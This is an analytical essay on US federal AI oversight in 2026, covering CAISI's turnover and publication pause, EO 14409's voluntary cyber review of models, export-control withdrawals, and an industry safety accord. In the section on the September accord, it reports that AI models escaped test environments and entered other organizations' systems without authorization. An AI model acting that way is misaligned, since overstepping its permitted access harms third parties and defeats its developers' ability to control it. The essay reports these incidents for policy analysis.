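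CAISI had strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI. But OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This is consistent with the gap in resources, but it is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because CAISI may have reported some findings privately.

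CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and replaced him within days. Sources told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. Mitchell gives no reason for the change, but the Washington Post, as summarized by MeriTalk, reported that Burns lost the job after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. That explanation is plausible because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

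Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). A Commerce official said everyone had understood the appointment to be interim (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still had not done so by early November. EO 14179 had no direct part in any of this turnover.

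### Publication and independence

In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed EO 14409, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. The Wall Street Journal, as summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. Concern was growing that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and detailed public findings might conceivably help them do so.

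The pause drew objections from both parties. In a letter on 30 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd called for CAISI to resume publishing research on frontier AI models, arguing that its published research on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked Lutnick to explain the pause and the changes of director.

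After the June instruction, CAISI published the Kimi K3 assessment and evaluations of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, all of which NIST lists among the center's work. The Associated Press was therefore too broad when it reported in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research", in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

In October, the renamed CAISSI joined the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in issuing guidance on AI incidents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from such incidents. Rogue agents are not among the three examples of "demonstrable risks" in Lutnick's 2025 statement, so the center's scope had widened again in practice. On 24 November, after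 the Associated Press story, CAISSI asked for comments on draft guidance about "uplift", the extent to which access to an AI system improves what a person can do. The comment period in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) runs until February 2027.

Findings on Chinese Communist Party propaganda did disappear from the published evaluations of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, reported that this earlier Moonshot model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, and 7 percent in English. The DeepSeek V4 evaluation in May 2026 had no comparable measurement, and the Kimi K3 assessment covered only cyber capabilities. Khanna objected that CAISI was leaving a gap in what the government knew about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The omission began before the June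 pause, even though the White House had specifically asked for such tests in the Action Plan.

The center's position in government also changed. In October, a White House official told The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The official cited problems coordinating with Commerce. The three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the center about six months earlier. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

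Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. The hopeful view has some support, since White House advisers had largely bypassed CAISI that summer when deciding how to handle new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. However, Cairncross had already helped stop the center's public reports, and its regular appropriation was still $10 million in November. NIST's location inside a political department had never guaranteed independence either, as Lutnick's comments on the DeepSeek results showed. But when the reports were public, outsiders could at least compare the testers' measurements with politicians' statements about them.

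### The bill to put the center into law

No statute defines the center's name or tasks, so Commerce can change either. The House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for a bill that would write the center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

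The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. Transformer reported instead that a House rule capping the authorization at $20 million stopped the funding amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Roll Call describes the meeting more specifically, and the funding cap may explain why Obernolte withdrew his funding amendment.

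The bill would also require a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed placing it in another department, such as Energy, because Commerce's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. The change would give the center more stability but would not oblige developers to submit models or act on its findings. The bill does not appear to have become law by December 2026.

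### Other federal programs

Biden's order had also led the Department of Homeland Security to create an AI Safety and Security Board of technology executives, researchers and public officials to advise on protecting critical infrastructure. The department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the AI board, on 20 January 2025, three days before Trump signed EO 14179. The order therefore cannot have caused the decision, which did not single out AI.

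The National AI Research Resource, a National Science Foundation (NSF) pilot program that gives researchers computing power and data, fared better. The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 in June 2026 for a bill to put it into statute. Obernolte, who also sponsored that bill, argued that universities needed such resources so that advanced research would not happen only inside large companies. He still described the goal as "safe and trustworthy AI". NSF's *Super Intelligence*, an overview of the agency's AI funding, now emphasizes discoveries, workforce training and economic competitiveness. This is close to the language of EO 14179, but a change in how NSF describes its funding does not show that it cut safety research.

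Elsewhere in NIST, work on evaluation and incidents continued under the Action Plan. In May 2026, more than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists several needs that participants identified, including clearer responsibilities among those who build, deploy and use a system when something goes wrong. In August, NIST released a draft framework to help organizations design their own AI tests, as ANSI reported in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

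## The return of government review in 2026

Government review of AI models came back in 2026 mainly because of the threat the newest models posed to computer systems. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. At first, Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Early access matters because defenders who get such a model a few weeks ahead of attackers can patch their software before it is attacked with the same tool.

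The administration had promised to remove barriers, but it now wanted to see models before their release. The White House's fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the AI Action Plan and the removal of Biden's AI policies as earlier steps in the same effort. This claim of continuity has some basis, because CAISI was already testing frontier models under the plan. It had expanded that work in May through agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The June order went further by bringing in the intelligence and security agencies and setting a period for the review.

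### The cancelled signing

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May 2026 but cancelled after his AI adviser, David Sacks, reportedly objected to it. One disputed point was how long the government could have exclusive access to a model, which fell from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 in the order Trump signed on 2 June. The signed text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026).

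The length of the review matters to anyone who thinks of AI as a race. That month, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. A 90-day review that delayed a model's release for the full period would use up more than a third of that lead, and a 30-day review about an eighth. Both figures overstate the loss, because a developer can do its own testing and keep working on its next model during the review.

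### What EO 14409 provides

Most of EO 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computers. Section 2 gave CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, 30 days to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies. CISA also had to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Section 4 told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

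Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review of models. The Treasury, the Defense Department (under its newer name, the Department of War) and the Department of Homeland Security share the lead. Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST's director, and the order does not mention CAISI.

The process starts with a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. Officials set a threshold on it, and any model above that is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" but does not require it.

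Officials then had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. Finally, it can work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

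The order sets a review period of up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe it as a wait before public release. Public release might come later, and the order specifies no interval between the two. The review could also be much shorter than 30 days.

Under Section 3(c), these provisions do not authorize a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also gives officials no power to delay a release if they find something alarming during the review.

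### Compared with Biden's order

| | EO 14110 (Biden, 2023) | EO 14409 (Trump, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Cyber capability above a threshold on a classified benchmark |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | No specific statute; access depends on developers' consent |
| Duty on developers | Mandatory reports on training, security and test results | None |
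| Risks covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and evasion of human control, among others | Cyber capabilities |
| Who tests | Developers, who report their results to Commerce | Federal agencies; the NSA director designates covered models |
| What is public | The thresholds and the proposed reporting rule, but not companies' reports | The order, but neither the benchmark nor the framework |
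| Power to block a release | None | None |

Each order is stricter than the other in some respects. Biden's order would have given officials information earlier, because companies had to report training runs they were still planning. The Trump order gives officials access to the model itself, so they can learn things that a developer's report might leave out.

A company can calculate whether it will cross a compute threshold before it starts training, and outsiders can argue about whether the number is sensible, but computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A capability threshold is closer to the danger, but no one can apply it until there is a model to test, and a developer cannot easily predict the result of a secret test.

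The largest difference is the narrower range of risks. A model that was very good at helping people make biological weapons but mediocre at hacking would fall outside section 3 of EO 14409. Developers could still offer such a model to CAISI under their separate agreements, which were not limited to cyber risks.

### From safety to security

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an "apparent shift" of attention in the order from AI safety, such as building human values into a model, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks and other outside threats. It also finds that the government's general approach has continued, still relying mostly on voluntary testing, existing agency powers and partnerships with companies.

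The reading is fair, although the examples do not quite fit section 3, which mainly addresses how people could use a powerful model against other computers. Biden's order covered that risk too, but it also covered the risk that a model might itself behave in ways its developers did not intend, which the later order leaves out.

Some of that concern remains in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which Trump signed on 5 June, three days after EO 14409. It directs the military and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also requires that the systems they adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Defense, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA must help companies improve the security of data centers and advanced AI, which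 could include joint testing. The memorandum made the government more eager to buy the models it was also going to review. Officials therefore have a practical reason to care whether a model is controllable, but also a reason to want it released quickly.

### Two models withdrawn and one held back

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

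Neither step depended on EO 14409. The voluntary framework did not yet exist in June, so Anthropic cannot have broken its terms. Commerce's authority over exports comes from Congress, and the order left it intact. The licensing ban in section 3(c) applies only to what "this section" authorizes. Section 5 rules out lawsuits based on the order, so Anthropic could not have sued solely on the promise of a voluntary system.

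Legal objections to the withdrawal must therefore rest on other grounds. Export-control law covers sending technology abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals, so it is an awkward basis for withdrawing a product that Americans also use. A developer might also argue that restricting a model restricts speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel accepted a similar argument in 1999 against export licensing of encryption source code, but the court later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case. Providing access to a model on a company's servers is also less like publishing than releasing source code is. Any lawsuit would be difficult because Congress exempted Commerce's export-control decisions from the usual grounds for judicial review of agencies.

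OpenAI's case is even harder to test in court, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein had titled their Lawfare analysis of the order *AI Governance by Phone Call*, which also fits the GPT-5.6 episode.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework at about the time the order required. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration has not published the framework, and in November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not release information about it.

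A coalition of advocacy groups had asked Trump to publish the framework on 9 September. In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they thanked the administration for its work on innovation and safety, but objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. The Commerce Department had at least put Biden's reporting rule out for public comment. The companies invited to discuss the new framework may know its terms, but startups, foreign customers and the public cannot find out how the review works.

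Keeping the benchmark secret is easier to defend than keeping the procedure secret. Publishing the test tasks could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. Those reasons do not apply to rules about how long a review takes, who sees the results or how a company can dispute a designation.

### Is it licensing?

An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. It argued that developers now have good reason to get the government's agreement before releasing a very capable model, whatever section 3(c) provides. Commerce has shown that it can take a model off the market, and developers cannot be sure what would lead it to do so again.

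A formal licensing system requires developers to apply, sets a standard for the decision and penalizes those who go ahead without permission. EO 14409 has no such requirement or penalty, and its standard determines only which models are covered, not which are fit for release. Two episodes in one summer are also weak evidence of a settled system, particularly since Anthropic's models were back within three weeks. But "voluntary" is a poor description of what happened to Anthropic. The arrangement probably works more like informal supervision, backed by the threat of export controls. That is worse for developers than a license in one respect, because a license would at least specify what they are allowed to do.

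The case for voluntary review is that it lets officials examine models early without waiting for Congress. The Congressional Research Service thought it could increase the chance of finding vulnerabilities and possible abuses before a model's release. The NSA also knows much about real attacks that outside testers do not, and a classified process lets it use that knowledge.

The same analysts said the review could fail if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to reveal the risks. Federal systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models would be an attractive target for spies. The order also relies on existing money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for its clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

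Refusal by companies looks like the smallest of these problems for now. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI had all agreed to CAISI testing by May, before Commerce used export controls against anyone. Their cooperation since June is weaker evidence of willingness, because they now know they might face such controls if they refuse. The quality of the reviews is harder to judge because the public sees neither the tests nor the results.

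Opponents of a larger government role worry about delay and distrust official discretion. They can accept that Mythos was dangerous in the wrong hands and still think that its developer was better placed than the NSA to decide who should have it, as Anthropic did in April. That argument is strongest when the developer is careful, and weaker when the developer is in a hurry or does not know what its own model is doing. By September, several companies had reported incidents in which they had not known what their models were doing.

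### The September accord

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents in which models reached beyond their tests. In these incidents, the developers failed to control their own models, and a review of what outsiders might do with a model would not necessarily catch such failures.

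Trump's response was an agreement with the industry. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, was not among the signatories. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

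- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies must ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
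- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The accord covers more kinds of risk than section 3 of EO 14409. It brings back biological and chemical dangers, and it deals directly with models that misbehave, a subject that had largely dropped out of the June order. But none of the four layers involves the government or requires a company to publish what its auditors find, and the text sets out no penalty. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

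Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". The same day, Vice President Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. That preference is consistent with EO 14179 but hard to reconcile with the export-control action in June. The administration has not publicly explained when it will trust a company to police itself and when it will step in.

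### A new name and a new task force

Trump also signed EO 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September. It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Trump had polled his social media followers on two names, and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the order applies its term to everything that federal law already defines as AI, including simple prediction software.

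The change applies to new documents and leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and presidential actions as they were, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The change does not affect which models the government reviews. Wiley warned that federal language could diverge from the terms in state laws and international standards. The order also gave Kratsios, as the president's science adviser, until 28 November to propose a legal definition to put to Congress. Any change to the statutory definition could affect every law that relies on it.

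On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and federal personnel office head Scott Kupor. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its job is to coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure.

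Trump did not publicly give the force any power to test models or delay their release. Commerce and the agencies named in EO 14409 remain responsible for those matters, though a group that reports directly to the president could easily end up settling disputes between them. Bessent's place on the force would make sense because his department shares the lead on the framework.

EO 14179 appears to remain in force. Trump cited it as authority for his order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). EO 14409 repeats EO 14179's goal of "global AI dominance" and revokes nothing. EO 14179 keeps "Artificial Intelligence" in its title because EO 14434 does not apply to earlier orders.
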